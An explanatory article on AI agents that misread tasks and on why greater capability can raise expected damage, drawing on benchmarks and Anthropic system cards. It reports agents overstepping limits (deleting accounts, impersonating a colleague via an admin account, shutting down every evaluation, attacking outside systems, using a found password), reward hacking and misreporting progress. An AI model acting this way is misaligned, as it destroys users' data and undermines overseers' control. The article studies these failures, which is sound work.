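# How greater capability can amplify the damage from a misunderstood task

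## What it means for an AI agent to misunderstand a task

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a software tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it produces a final message instead of another action. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unsaid. Task misinterpretation, or *misreading*, happens when the agent's understanding of the task differs from what the person wanted in a way that matters to the outcome. An agent that misreads a task can do more than give a wrong answer, as a chatbot would. It may edit files, send messages and alter databases, perhaps competently, for a purpose nobody had in mind.

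Some expect misunderstood tasks to become less of a problem as models improve, because a model with a better grasp of language and context should guess right more often and notice more often when it is guessing. Others expect the problem to grow. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists misread intentions among the risks of agents and expects the risk to intensify as agents become more capable and businesses trust them with more consequential actions.

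### From an instruction to an action

Around the model sits the *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools, context and permissions (some papers say harness). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. The user's sentence comes at the end of it. Before that come the model's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any preferences that the developer or user has saved in files, and the current working directory.
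2. The model reads all of this and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user. The message may report finished work or ask a question, and either way control returns to the person.

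When the accumulated text nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version and the run continues. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from first step to last, and its *trajectory* is the full record of that attempt.

The agent interprets the task in the same stretch of text generation that produces its first command, because the loop has no separate stage for working out what the person meant. This working interpretation, or *framing*, covers what the task is, what it applies to and what counts as done. Codex has a tool for writing down a plan, but a plan lists steps and may not include the framing they depend on. A run stops when the model stops requesting tools, which in practice means when the work satisfies the agent's framing. Unless someone has built in a check, nothing then compares the result with what the person wanted.

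### The churned users

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for studying where agents break down as tasks get longer. In one of the failures it lists, a user asks an agent that answers questions from a company's database to "show churned users". Churned users are customers who have left, but companies define churn in different ways, and the request does not include a definition. The agent counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, which is not the organisation's definition.

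Suppose the company sells tax software on annual contracts and counts a customer as churned once the contract has lapsed. Most of its paying customers log in only for a few weeks each spring. In November, a rule that labels customers as churned after 30 days without a login would mislabel nearly all of them.

In a mild case of misunderstanding, the agent frames the request by assuming that "churned" means no login for 30 days, that the question applies to the table of users, and that a list will finish the job. It plans to find the column that records the last login, filter on it and sort the result. It then runs two or three correct queries and presents a sorted list of churned users in its final message. An analyst may see at once that the number of users is absurd, or may paste it into a slide.

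In the severe version, the user asks the agent to delete the churned users' accounts. The agent misreads the same word in the same way, writes equally correct queries, and deletes the accounts of people who have paid for the year. The second case is worse only because of what happens after the misreading, which depends on what the agent has permission to do, whether anyone checks before it acts, and whether the company has a backup.

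### When a difference counts

People rarely share exactly the same idea of a task, so the definition needs a threshold. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, offers one, after a review of nine fields that study miscommunication. Let $M$ be the meaning a speaker sought to communicate and $\hat{M}$ the meaning the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding occurs when

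$$d(M, \hat{M}) \geq \tau$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two meanings are and $\tau$ is the point at which the difference becomes material. A difference is material if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. Abbaschian puts no numbers on $d$ or $\tau$, so the formula is a way of keeping the parts separate and not something anyone can compute yet.

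Whether a small difference in interpretation counts as a misunderstanding depends on what the agent does with the result. Suppose a company defines an inactive account as one with no login for 31 days, and the agent uses 30. The difference hardly matters if the agent is making a slide about long-term trends. But if it is deleting inactive accounts, customers who last logged in 30 days ago will wrongly lose their data.

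A misreading is still a misreading if nobody ever notices it. An ambiguous request is not enough to make one. Abbaschian treats ambiguity as a property of the message, and an agent that guesses the intended meaning correctly has not misread the request. A listener who understands a request but rejects it has disagreed with it rather than misunderstood it.

Misunderstandings can also vary separately in how often they occur, how large they are on average, and how readily the parties can discover and correct them, which Abbaschian calls recoverability. Recoverability doesn't depend only on size. A large misunderstanding may produce oddities that anyone would notice, while a small but consequential one leaves the exchange looking normal. The error in the list of churned users is easier to catch in November, when the list contains nearly every customer, than in April, when it contains a plausible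 number of the wrong ones.

### Where misreadings come from

A misunderstood task is most often blamed on an *underspecified instruction*, one that leaves open the action, its target, its scope or the standard of success. A single verb can be enough to make an instruction underspecified. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents abstain when they should not act, includes instructions to "finalize" something, which can mean saving it or sending it. *AM-Bench* (2026) sorts the gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or a constraint, and by whether the information is missing or ambiguous. Far fewer runs reached completion when the goal was underspecified. When a constraint was missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but every completed run broke the constraint while appearing finished.

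*LHAW* (2026) also distinguishes requests that have several valid readings, each leading to a complete answer, from requests that lack information anyone would need to succeed. The two are hard for an agent to tell apart, as the churned-users request shows. Without the company's definition, the agent cannot get the right list, but any definition it chooses will produce a list that looks complete.

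The agent contributes to this kind of misreading by committing to one reading of an underspecified request and acting on it without asking, which *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls "interpretation-level misalignment". In the paper's example, an agent takes an instruction as authority to pay overdue tickets automatically, which the user never mentioned. The category differs slightly from misreading because an unjustified guess can turn out right.

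An agent can also misread an instruction that is clear and complete. In a robot task from Wang and colleagues' HORIZON table, the instruction is to put a block in the mismatching bowl, but the agent puts it in the bowl of the same colour. The agent followed the main action but missed the qualifier. Agents make the same mistake with words like "except" and "only if".

The third source is a *false premise*, a wrong and unverified belief about the task or the environment that later steps depend on. Suppose the agent does look up the company's definition of churn, but finds a document that the company withdrew two years ago. It has read the request with some care, but it is working on the wrong task because it believes the definition is still current. Only some false premises make an agent misunderstand the task. In another HORIZON case, an agent assumes every database table has a column called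 `created_at`. It is mistaken about the database but not about what the user wants, and the database will probably return an error.

These sources overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues list the robot and the mismatching bowl twice in the HORIZON table, once as a partly understood instruction and once as a false assumption, because the agent may have mistaken the task for the more common matching version. Both descriptions fit, since the behaviour alone does not show whether the agent missed the word or read it but followed a habit.

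The best evidence from real use of how common misunderstandings are comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, and used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. In 26.95% of these episodes, the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of the request. They traced 44.10% of those misreadings to an underspecified instruction. In the typical case they describe, the agent made a vague request concrete in a plausible way. For example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly.

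The 44% is a rough figure, because the model's labels for causes matched the human experts' only 72% of the time. The method also finds only misreadings that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat.

### Failures that look similar

Several different causes would each result in the same accounts being wrongly deleted. The table applies each cause to the severe version of the example, where the correct rule is the company's (a lapsed contract).

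| Failure | What happens to the request to delete churned users |
|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent takes "churned" to mean no login for 30 days and deletes on that basis. |
| Execution error | The agent has the right rule but writes a query that reverses the date comparison. |
| Forgetting a stated constraint | The user said at the start to spare accounts under legal hold. Two hundred steps later the agent deletes them too. |
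| Reward hacking | The agent has the right rule, but an automatic check looks only at whether the table got smaller, so it deletes whatever is quickest to delete. |
| Goal misgeneralization | Training has left the model with the goal of shrinking databases, where its developers intended it to follow requests. |
| Deliberate disobedience | The agent understands the request and deletes a different set of accounts anyway. |

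A rough way to tell these failures apart is to imagine interrupting the agent to say that "churned" means a lapsed contract. If that is new information and the agent changes course, it had misread the task. The agents that wrote a faulty query, gamed the check, or disobeyed already had the definition. The forgetful agent needs a reminder about legal holds instead. Goal misgeneralization is a property of the model, not of a single run. Training has instilled a goal that differs from the intended one, and explaining one word will not remove it. The test works better when judged by what the agent does next than by how it explains itself, since an agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

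It is sometimes unclear whether an agent misunderstood a task or made a mistake in carrying it out. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, a user asks an agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent chooses the tool that sends money. It may have misunderstood who was to pay whom, or it may have understood the request and picked the wrong tool. The action alone doesn't show which happened, but the earlier steps of the trajectory might.

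An agent can also forget an important part of a task that it understood correctly at the start. Wang and colleagues give the HORIZON case of a user who tells a database agent never to touch the payments schema, the part of the database that holds payment records. During a later clean-up, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables. The instruction was still in the text the model received, but the model failed to apply it. Checking when the agent's understanding of the task went wrong helps distinguish forgetting from misreading.

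Misreading a task is not the most common visible way for a coding agent to disappoint its user. Tang and colleagues found that agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes, and most of these violations looked like failures to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. Faulty code for the right task accounted for 17.82%. An episode could carry more than one label, so these shares overlap.

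### Two hard cases

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write a task specification as four parts, $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$: the outcome to reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and the budget. An agent can understand the request, and so be right about $G$, but still exceed its authority by acting outside $\mathcal{A}$.

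Their running example comes from a simulated software company. An agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is. It is logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renames its own account "Alex Turner". It then sends the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. The agent understood the goal from the start. It exceeded its authority by renaming the account, and it kept waiting because it wrongly assumed the message had reached Alex. It would be a stretch to call either mistake a misreading of the task.

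Whether overstepping counts as misunderstanding depends on why the agent did it. A framing of a task includes its scope, so an agent that wrongly takes a request as permission has misread the request. Tang and colleagues describe agents that treated a developer's question about code as permission to rewrite it, and they also labelled 39.29% of their overreach cases as misread intent. An agent that knows it lacks permission to delete accounts, but finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it, has understood the request well enough, and this different kind of failure calls for different defences.

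An agent can misunderstand a task even when it follows the instruction exactly. Suppose a manager knows what they want but misspeaks, saying "delete" when they mean "archive". An agent that takes the word literally has misunderstood the task, because its idea of the task differs from what the manager wanted in a way that matters. The definition doesn't assign blame, and even a careful reader of the sentence would have done no better. The agent wrongly assumed that the manager's words matched what they wanted, and it could have checked by asking.

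Suppose the manager really does want the churned accounts gone, mistakenly believing that they are slowing the database down. The manager has chosen the wrong remedy, and an attentive assistant might have said so, but the agent has understood what the manager wanted it to do. If this counted as a misreading, so would every case of someone following bad advice.

### The error of the third kind

Statisticians met this problem long before there were agents. Their textbooks describe two kinds of error in testing a hypothesis: seeing an effect that is not there, and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". (The phrase "type III error" has since picked up other technical meanings.)

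In Kimball's first example, an engineer brought a busy statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes. The engineer's method could not detect particles below 0.7, so he or she asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution when the small values are missing. The statistician handed over an article on that problem, and both were satisfied. But the nineteen numbers were fixed diameters, not the sizes of sampled particles. At each diameter, the engineer had measured the percentage of larger particles in a liquid. Those percentages were the data, and they required a different method. The mistake came to light only because one of the engineer's calculations fell far outside the range of a table in the article.

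Kimball blamed poor communication on both sides. The researcher may not have the problem clear, or may not want to take up the expert's time, and the expert may not ask. Kimball wrote that the statistician usually gives the right answer to the question asked, but that the question often has little bearing on the real problem. The error of the third kind is therefore broader than misreading a task in one respect, because it includes the manager with the wrong remedy. It is narrower in another, because the answer has to be right, which takes some competence. An agent that misreads "churned" and then cannot write a working query has misread the task without committing an error of the third kind.

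Later writers made the idea more general. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as a probability, namely the chance that someone works out an answer to the wrong problem instead of the one that needed solving. This definition puts it in the same form as the other two error rates, but it is much harder to estimate. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, proposed a method for reducing such errors in decision-making. In another of Kimball's cases, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend for a way to compare two correlations and got a standard method that did not fit the data. The friend found out only because they later happened to attend the same seminar. Kimball observed that such errors become known only when somebody corrects them, and that for each one corrected there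 must be many that never come to light.

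## When greater capability raises the expected damage

A stronger agent might misread fewer tasks and still do more harm, if the misreadings that remain go further or are harder to catch. Writing the expected damage as a product keeps these effects apart:

$$D = N \times m \times (1 - r) \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks people delegate, and $m$ is the share of them that the agent misreads. Of those misreadings, $r$ is the share that the user, an automatic check or the agent itself corrects before they do harm, and $s$ is the average damage from each one not corrected in time. The examples below measure damage in hours of repair work, though money or lost records would also work.

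The formula holds by definition for any agent, provided that $s$ is averaged over only the uncorrected misreadings, so the factors can change together. If reviewers start catching minor mistakes but keep missing serious ones, both $r$ and $s$ rise, even though no single misreading has become more harmful.

### How capability could move each factor

The number of delegated tasks, $N$, will probably rise. A company that lets an agent draft database queries this year may let a better one run the nightly clean-up next year. More tasks mean more total damage even if the agent is no worse at any of them. They also mean more useful work, which $D$ doesn't measure, so a higher $D$ alone is not a reason to return to the weaker agent.

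The misreading rate, $m$, should fall on any given task as agents become more capable. But people tend to give stronger agents harder tasks, which leave more room for misunderstanding, so the rate across all the tasks they delegate could fall more slowly or not at all.

Greater capability could increase or decrease correction, $r$. A stronger agent may notice halfway through that its results make no sense. For example, it should notice this if it finds in November that nearly every customer of a tax software company has "churned". But it may also finish before anyone looks, and produce a polished report that gives a reviewer little reason for doubt. People also check less once an agent has been right many times in a row.

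As for $s$, incompetence limits the damage. An agent that misreads "churned" and then writes a query that fails deletes no accounts. A stronger agent that makes the same mistake writes a query that works, gets around the database's limit on bulk deletions, and removes the same customers from the mailing system for consistency. But skill can also reduce the damage. A careful agent might export a copy of the accounts before deleting them, and then the misreading would take an hour to fix.

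*Conditional amplification* means that greater capability raises $s$, so an uncorrected misreading does more damage. *Total amplification* means that greater capability raises $D$, even after accounting for any fall in how often misreadings occur. Either can happen without the other. If misreadings become twice as harmful but ten times rarer, conditional amplification occurs but $D$ falls. If people delegate twice as many tasks to a stronger agent and nothing else changes, $D$ doubles without conditional amplification.

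### Two illustrative cases

The table compares a weaker agent with two possible stronger ones. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | $N$ | $m$ | $r$ | $s$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 100 | 10% | 80% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Stronger agent, damage rises | 100 | 4% | 60% | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Stronger agent, damage falls | 100 | 1% | 80% | 5 hours | 1 hour |

The weaker agent misreads ten tasks in a hundred. Someone corrects eight in time, and the other two cause an hour of damage each. In the middle row, the agent misreads only four, but an average of 1.6 go uncorrected and cause ten hours of damage each. Expected damage is eight times higher, even though misreadings fell by more than half. In the last row, misreadings are ten times rarer and only five times more harmful, so expected damage halves.

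With $N$ fixed, total amplification depends on whether $(1-r) \times s$ grows by a larger factor than $m$ shrinks. A benchmark that measures only how often agents misunderstand their instructions isn't enough to determine this. Small changes in $r$ also matter more than they appear to, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the share of misreadings that get through, just as a fall from 80% to 60% does.

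The good outcome in the last row holds only if the company keeps assigning 100 tasks. If it gives the new agent 300 because the agent is more reliable, $D$ becomes 3 hours, more than with the weaker agent, even though the expected damage per task is half what it was.

### What the average hides

An average of ten hours could mean that every uncorrected misreading causes about ten hours of damage, or that 99 in every 100 cause six minutes and the last one causes 990 hours. $D$ is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to detect from experience.

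Suppose the stronger agent in the middle row has damage of this second kind, and the company watches it for 1,000 tasks. The company should expect about 16 uncorrected misreadings, and the chance that none of them is severe is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. In that case the company will estimate $s$ at six minutes and $D$ at about 0.16 hours per hundred tasks, and conclude that the new agent does a twelfth of the old one's damage, when it actually does eight times as much as the old one.

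Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. A standard example is the power law, in which the probability that damage exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so sample estimates of the average converge slowly. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average is infinite. It is unclear whether damage from misread tasks follows a power law, and any real company's losses are limited. But a company can't recover from a loss large enough to close it, even if a thousand other mistakes do little damage, so two agents with the same $D$ may differ a lot in how safe they are to use.

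Some real failures of AI agents look like this. In an assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how its models attacked real outside systems during exercises in which they had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. Its pre-release tests had not revealed the problem, and when it later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as severe. But when Anthropic rebuilt the conditions of one incident in simulation, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Because the behaviour was common within a rare situation, an average over ordinary tasks would miss it almost completely, and would stop being a good guide if that kind of situation became more common.

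### The mountain guide

The best-known statement that a better-behaved model can carry more risk comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure it had, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

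Anthropic compares this to mountain guiding. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in more danger, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

On the same easy hill, the seasoned guide would presumably be safer than a novice. But a guide who is better on every particular mountain can still have the worse accident record, largely because they lead harder climbs. The comparison shows that greater capability can increase total damage, but not how often the added danger of harder climbs outweighs the benefit of greater skill.

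The card gives three more specific reasons, which concern different factors in $D$:

- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention. Anthropic explicitly includes intentions that come from dangerous misunderstandings of what a user asked for. This is conditional amplification, a rise in $s$.
- When it uses complex tools, a more capable model often works in ways that an average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. This lowers $r$.
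- People can usefully give a more capable model more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have an incentive to watch it less closely. Less watching lowers $r$, while more powerful tools raise $s$.

Anthropic adds that its staff came to use Mythos Preview quite broadly, which raises $N$. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains the apparent paradox more briefly, saying that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. That covers $s$ but leaves out oversight and use, which are the parts users can change. The third reason would mostly not apply to a company that gave the new model the same tasks, permissions and amount of review as the old one.

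### How much the destructive actions fell

Anthropic measured the fall in bad behaviour in two main ways. In the first, it put a model partway through a simulated task that was hard to finish without side effects, with time pressure and no human to ask. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective, for instance because it gave up too early, another 0.5% of the time. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, lists the combined failure rates from Anthropic's chart as 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for its successor Opus 4.6, and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Because these totals include ineffective runs, they don't show exactly how much destructive actions fell.

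For the second test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which one of its models had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that point and let a model choose the next action. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18–25% of cases, against 40–48% for Opus 4.6. These rates are high because the test uses only sessions in which a model had already acted destructively. Anthropic warns that the size of the gap depends heavily on which sessions it used.

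The failure rate fell about tenfold on one test and by roughly half on the other. For total damage to rise in real use, the other factors would together have to grow more than tenfold if the first fall carried over, or more than double if the second did. Anthropic published no estimate of that growth. Its conclusion about overall risk is a judgement, supported by reasoning and by incidents from its own offices.

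In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end a particular evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, an early version posted internal technical material on a public web page, although the user had not wanted it public. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all involved early versions, which were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic believes the final version is greatly improved.

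According to the card, reckless or destructive actions became unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. This is decent evidence for conditional amplification, meaning more damage when a failure does occur. It is weaker evidence that skill was the cause, because staff were also giving the model wider permissions and checking on it less often. It is weaker still as evidence for total amplification, meaning more damage overall, because nobody outside the company can compare the total damage done by this model with that done by less capable ones.

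### How far the argument applies to misreadings

Anthropic's argument covers many kinds of failure, and misunderstood tasks may be a small share of them. The researcher may have lost the evaluations because the model misunderstood which ones to end, or because it understood and chose a careless method. Some of the other incidents were clearly not misunderstandings. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during unwanted actions, it regularly found signs that the model represented its actions as breaking a rule.

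The company's formal risk rating is even less relevant to misunderstood tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the card, rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating concerns the chance that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with them in a way that makes later, much larger harms more likely. It expressly excludes "honest mistakes", which most misreadings presumably are, so it cannot be read as an estimate of $D$. The reasons for expecting a higher $s$ and a lower $r$ still apply to misreadings, because a skilled agent's actions reach just as far when it has misunderstood a request.

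Anthropic, the model's developer, is the source of these claims. It chose the tests, used its own models to grade some of them, and holds the records of the incidents. It has an obvious interest in calling its model the best-aligned so far. Calling it the riskiest is more awkward for a company, although it also advertises the model's power. The claim about risk probably deserves more trust than the claim about alignment, but neither is an independent measurement.

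### What happened with later models

If the pattern in the Mythos Preview card held generally, later models would misbehave less often but do more damage when they did. The next cards only partly fit this pattern.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single underlying model, the company's most capable at the time, released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic repeated the test that restarts real coding sessions just before a destructive action, but let each model take up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its destructive actions tended to have wider effects. They reached shared databases, while Mythos Preview more often damaged local code. Both models were more prone to such actions than Opus 4.8, a less capable model that Anthropic had described as similar to Mythos Preview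 on most alignment measures. Anthropic called the result an apparent regression, but noted that it flags only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

Unlike the incidents, this comparison started every model from the same sessions, with the same task and access, so the wider damage can't be explained by people giving Mythos 5 harder work. This suggests that $s$ can rise through the model's own choices. However, Anthropic considers Mythos 5 only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, so the difference between those two may come more from their training than from their capability. The scores also came from another Claude model that judged simulated actions, and an action with wide effects doesn't necessarily do serious harm.

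The June results also don't show the improvement that made the mountain guide's case puzzling. Mythos 5 took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8, and their reach was greater. The card's only evidence on misreadings in particular is a brief observation that Anthropic quotes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, but it still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions.

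The risk ratings rose or stayed level. Mythos 5 kept the rating of "very low", again with the remark that this was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a cheaper and less capable line, also rates alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. By September the rating had risen to "low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This increase doesn't show that the newer model was more dangerous. Anthropic raised the rating in August because the cybersecurity incidents had left it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

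Some of the behaviour had improved in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that it ignored explicit constraints less than any of the company's earlier models, though its overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than that of Opus 5, another recent model. In the simulated version of the cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed comparable behaviour about 30% of the time. Both score slightly higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may explain part of the improvement. If so, a developer's choices can lower the failure rate even as capability rises.

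## Whether stronger models notice that a task is unclear

The misreading rate, $m$, should fall with capability mainly because stronger models should cope better with unclear instructions. An agent can avoid misreading an unclear request by correctly guessing what the person meant. Otherwise, it has to recognise that the request has several readings, then either ask which one applies or abstain until it has more information. Recognising ambiguity and acting on it are separate abilities, because a model can detect that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway.

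In the case of the churned users, an agent might guess that "churned" means a lapsed contract because it has seen that the company sells annual contracts. Or it might recognise that the word could mean several things here. Recognition alone won't save anyone's account. The agent also has to look up the definition, ask for it, or at least state its assumption where the user will see it in time. (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents along these lines, into asking, stating an assumption and showing no sign of noticing.)

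### Guessing the intended reading

Stronger agents can work out more of what an instruction leaves unsaid. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, after a language model had removed much of the detail. The agents could not ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing detail by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba, supplied some of the missing facts from its own knowledge. It may have guessed well, or it may have seen these public projects in training.

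Guessing stops working when the missing fact could be almost anything. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took short programming problems and removed the goal or a technical constraint, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems after clarification and 9% without it. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones also struggle when only one person knows the missing fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) gave four frontier models planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld facts that only the person in charge knew. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts.

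Many ambiguous questions have several legitimate answers, so the model has to guess which one the person wants. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* with 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches with possible readings listed by annotators. One question is who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. The answer is Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. The researchers scored each model twice, once against a single reading they picked at random and once against any valid reading.

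Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the six models, answered 59.1% of questions correctly under the chosen reading and 75.6% under any reading. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 33.1% and 43.2%. The stronger model gave acceptable answers far more often, but about the same share of each model's acceptable answers, 77–78%, fitted the chosen reading. The stronger model had little chance to do better on this measure, because the imagined user's intended reading was chosen at random. Real users' intentions aren't random, and a model with more information about the user and the setting may well guess them better, but this kind of dataset can't test that.

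Clarifying the question also helped the stronger model more. Stating the intended reading raised Gemini's score by 9.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 0.6, probably because the smaller model often couldn't answer correctly under any reading.

### Recognising that there are several readings

A model can notice an ambiguity only if it knows about more than one of the possibilities. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film has no reason to ask which one the user means.

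Let $\mathcal{W}(x)$ be the set of answers that are correct under at least one reading of the question $x$, and let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the subset that a particular model can give. The size of $\mathcal{W}(x)$ is the question's *world ambiguity*, which is the same for everybody. The size of $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is its *model ambiguity*, which depends on what the model knows. To estimate $\mathcal{M}(x)$, the researchers spelled out each reading for the model and checked whether it reliably gave the matching answer. Larger, more capable models could answer more of the readings, and they could give more answers to questions with greater world ambiguity. Even the strongest model fell well short of giving every answer in $\mathcal{W}(x)$.

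A model may be able to answer a reading that somebody has spelled out but not think of it unprompted, so a closer test of recognition is to ask the model to list every plausible answer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues did this with 100 carefully checked questions and scored how well each list matched the answers the model could give. The average score out of 100 rose from 23 for Qwen3-4B to 41 for Qwen3-30B, 59 for GPT-5.4-mini and 68 for GPT-5.5. On ambiguous requests for database queries, however, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4-mini, scoring 52 against 53. So capability seems to help with recognition, at least for factual questions and when somebody asks for the alternatives.

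The pattern is less consistent when the model only has to judge whether a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Most of the models correctly identified around 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of that success came from a general tendency to label questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It recognised about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones, although it was far from the weakest model tested.

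Researchers have also looked for signs of recognition in the numerical states a model computes while reading a question. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers on these states in six open models and could tell from them whether a question was answerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for models trained to reason step by step, whose internal states indicated that a problem had no solution but which then failed to abstain. A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and the signal may be partly superficial. In conversations, the classifiers of Kamiński and colleagues did no better than one that looked only at which words appeared.

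### Asking about it

The models that Su and Cardie tested rarely acted on what they recognised. When asked the same questions in the ordinary way, the models answered more than 95% of the time in most conditions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Baan and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models, which by default asked for clarification or abstained on about 3% of questions.

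These low rates are less alarming than they look, because the questions were mostly trivia. A user who wanted the other *Jungle Book* film can just say so, and a chatbot that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome. A model that is about to delete accounts should ask more often. Agents need to be tested to find out whether they do, since models that answer trivia directly may or may not behave the same way when the task is riskier.

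Su and Cardie also found that adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the passages didn't help the models recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat supporting passages as a sign that the question has an answer. This is more worrying for agents, which spend much of a run collecting material. By the same logic, an agent that finds a column called `last_login` may become surer that it knows what "churned" means, although the column only makes one of the readings easy to compute.

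Models ask for clarification more often when a question is missing something obvious, but still not often. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models were given questions that no longer mentioned the thing they were about, and they asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. The rate varied little between models, from 31.7% to 35.9%. Guessing lowered accuracy. Among the 469 cases in which a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version, 97 answers went from right to wrong when information was missing, and 20 went from wrong to right.

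### Why models that know more readings may ask less

Baan and colleagues also gave the models explicit permission to clarify, abstain or answer, and found that the larger models often answered directly. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models can identify more of the possible readings, since identifying more than one reading is a reason to ask which is meant.

Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Tang, Tomov and colleagues counted a reading if the model could answer it once it was spelled out. Baan and colleagues drew ten answers from each model to the original question and compared them. Gemini's ten answers all agreed for about half the questions, while the smaller models' answers varied much more. A large model could therefore know both films and still name Scarlett Johansson in all ten answers.

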